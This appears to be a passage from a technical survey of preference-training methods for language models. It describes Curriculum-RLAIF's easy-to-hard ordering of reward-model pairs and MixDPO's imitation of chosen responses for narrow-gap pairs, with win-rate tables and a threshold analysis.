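*Curriculum learning* presents a model with easy examples before hard ones, so training can include narrow-gap pairs without starting with them. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reward models trained on labels from a language model, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

They control the gap through the prompts. A language model answers each request in three ways: with an instruction to answer well, with an instruction to answer badly, and with no extra instruction. The reward model then trains on four kinds of pair, in this order:

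1. a deliberately good answer against a deliberately bad one
2. an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one
3. a deliberately good answer against an ordinary one
4. two ordinary answers

Only the last kind of pair needs a judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the other three, the instructions determine the label, so three quarters of the labels require no work beyond writing the responses. A preliminary test supported leaving the ordinary pairs until last. The Llama judge agreed with human labels on summaries less often when the raters had recorded lower confidence.

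Lin and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The table gives win rates averaged over five runs.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Gemma 2B, harmless (%) | Gemma 2B, helpful (%) | Gemma 2B, summaries (%) | Llama 3 8B, harmless (%) | Llama 3 8B, helpful (%) | Llama 3 8B, summaries (%) |
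|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good against bad only | 83 | 87 | 77 | 85 | 88 | 81 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 83 | 86 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Ordinary pairs, widest score margin first | 88 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| All four kinds in order | 92 | 93 | 88 | 93 | 95 | 92 |

Each method used the same number of pairs, and the full curriculum did best in every column. On most tasks, using only the pairs with the widest gaps or only those with the narrowest did much worse.

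The second and third rows isolate the effect of order because they use the same kind of data. Sorting helped the Gemma model on all three tasks. It helped the Llama model on summaries but made it worse on the other two. At least part of the full curriculum's advantage over the sorted pairs must therefore come from its wider mixture of gaps. This would agree with Gao and colleagues, who found that sorting the easy pairs made little difference. It also fits the theoretical argument for chains of intermediate comparisons in noise-contrastive estimation, although that argument does not involve the order of training.

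### Imitating the chosen response in narrow-gap pairs

Pang and colleagues went on to ask whether narrow-gap pairs could be useful with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs with a score margin of at least 0.5, from widest to narrowest. For the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, it ignores the rejected response and trains the model to imitate the chosen one, using the loss

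loss = −(1/|y_c|) log π(y_c | x),

where |y_c| is the number of tokens in the chosen response.

Pang and colleagues expected imitation to prevent likelihood displacement, since nothing lowers the probability of the rejected response. Imitation should also make label errors less harmful. If two answers are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the model imitates, whereas DPO would lower the probability of an answer that may be slightly better than the chosen one.

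| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 3.9 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 7.7 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but for Llama 3 it did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts. On Argilla-7k, MixDPO raised the Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 9.2 per cent, while DPO lowered it slightly, to 2.9 per cent.

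Pang and colleagues also trained a Llama model that stopped after the DPO stage, so it never used the narrow-gap pairs. Adding the imitation stage clearly improved the length-corrected win rate, but not the raw win rate. They report that imitation counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. The narrow-gap pairs may therefore have helped mainly by making answers shorter, and any other set of good answers of ordinary length might have done the same.

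The results are also sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 on the score margin, the length-corrected win rate was 14.4 per cent. Raising the threshold to 1 moved 18,653 pairs to the imitation stage and lowered the win rate to 6.5 per cent, below ordinary DPO. At 1.5, the model imitated about half of the dataset and its win rate was 3.8 per cent, almost exactly what it had been at the start. Because imitation comes last, a long imitation stage may undo what the model learned from DPO. Mixing the two losses throughout training might avoid this, but the two-stage results support imitation only for roughly the tenth of pairs with the smallest score margins.
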